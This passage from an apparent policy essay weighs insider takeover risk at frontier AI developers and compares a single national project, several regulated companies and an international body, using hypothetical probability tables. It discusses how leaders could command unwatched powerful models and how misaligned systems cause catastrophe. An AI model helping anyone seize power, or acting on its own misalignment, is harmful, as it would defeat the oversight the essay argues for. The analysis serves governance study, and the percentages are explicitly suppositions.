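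The larger gap in preventing a takeover is that all these rules concern votes. They determine who appoints directors, but a plotter would only need to be able to give orders to a powerful model that nobody else was watching. The trust could replace the board that employs him, but only if it found out in time. METR's staff inside the company might notice something if their remit includes how senior people use unreleased models. Every frontier developer needs this kind of internal control, whoever owns its shares.

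### Fewer developers or more

Limiting the number of developers reduces the chance that one of them builds a misaligned system or has one stolen, but it leaves more power with those that remain. Suppose each developer has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe through misalignment or theft, and a 10% chance of having leaders who try to take power. An attempt would succeed 80% of the time if there were one developer, but 5% of the time if four rivals with similar systems could resist it.

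| Chance of catastrophe | One project | Five companies |
|---|---|---|
| From misalignment or theft | 5% | 23% |
| From a takeover by insiders | 8% | 2% |
| Total, roughly | 13% | 25% |
| Total if each developer's misalignment and theft risk falls to 1% | 9% | 7% |

The single project is safer if each developer's risk is 5%, and the five companies are safer if it is 1%. The two are about equal at 1.5%. Better alignment and security therefore reduce the danger directly and also strengthen the case for having several developers. The result also depends on the rivals staying close. If they were so far behind that half of all attempts succeeded, the risk of a takeover with five companies would rise from 2% to about 20%, and having five companies would be worse on both counts.

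A single national project could end the race between domestic companies, so it could stop after a worrying test without a domestic rival overtaking it. It would also have only one site to guard. But it is the most dangerous arrangement if the wrong person takes charge, because no one else in the country would have comparable power. To be acceptable, it would need legislators and courts with their own access to its models, auditors who don't report to its director, and systems that refuse unlawful orders from anyone, including the president. The Pentagon's reaction to two restrictions makes it doubtful that an administration would readily accept all of these conditions.

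Several regulated companies could watch one another, and employees who objected to a project could leave for a competitor. This arrangement works best if a regulator can stop any of the companies from releasing a dangerous system, so that competition doesn't erode their precautions. The companies would check one another's leaders better than they would check the government, because the government can switch to a more willing supplier when one refuses. Legal limits on government use matter most under this arrangement.

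An international body could in principle do well on both counts. It would build few systems, and it could require several governments to approve any important use, so no single leader could turn the systems against his own people or another country. But the country hosting the computers might seize them, or member governments might agree to help one another stay in power. Since the United States and China have not agreed even to slow down, an international body is the least likely of the three to exist soon.

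For now, several regulated companies look like the best choice, provided that regulators can reduce the risk from each. Governments could later merge the companies into a national or international project if the risk proved too high, but a leader who already had sole control of an AGI would be unlikely to give it up. Governments can also ease the conflict by separating who builds AGI from who controls it. A country could allow only two or three secure sites to train the most powerful models and still give many independent institutions the right to inspect those models, use them and block their misuse.
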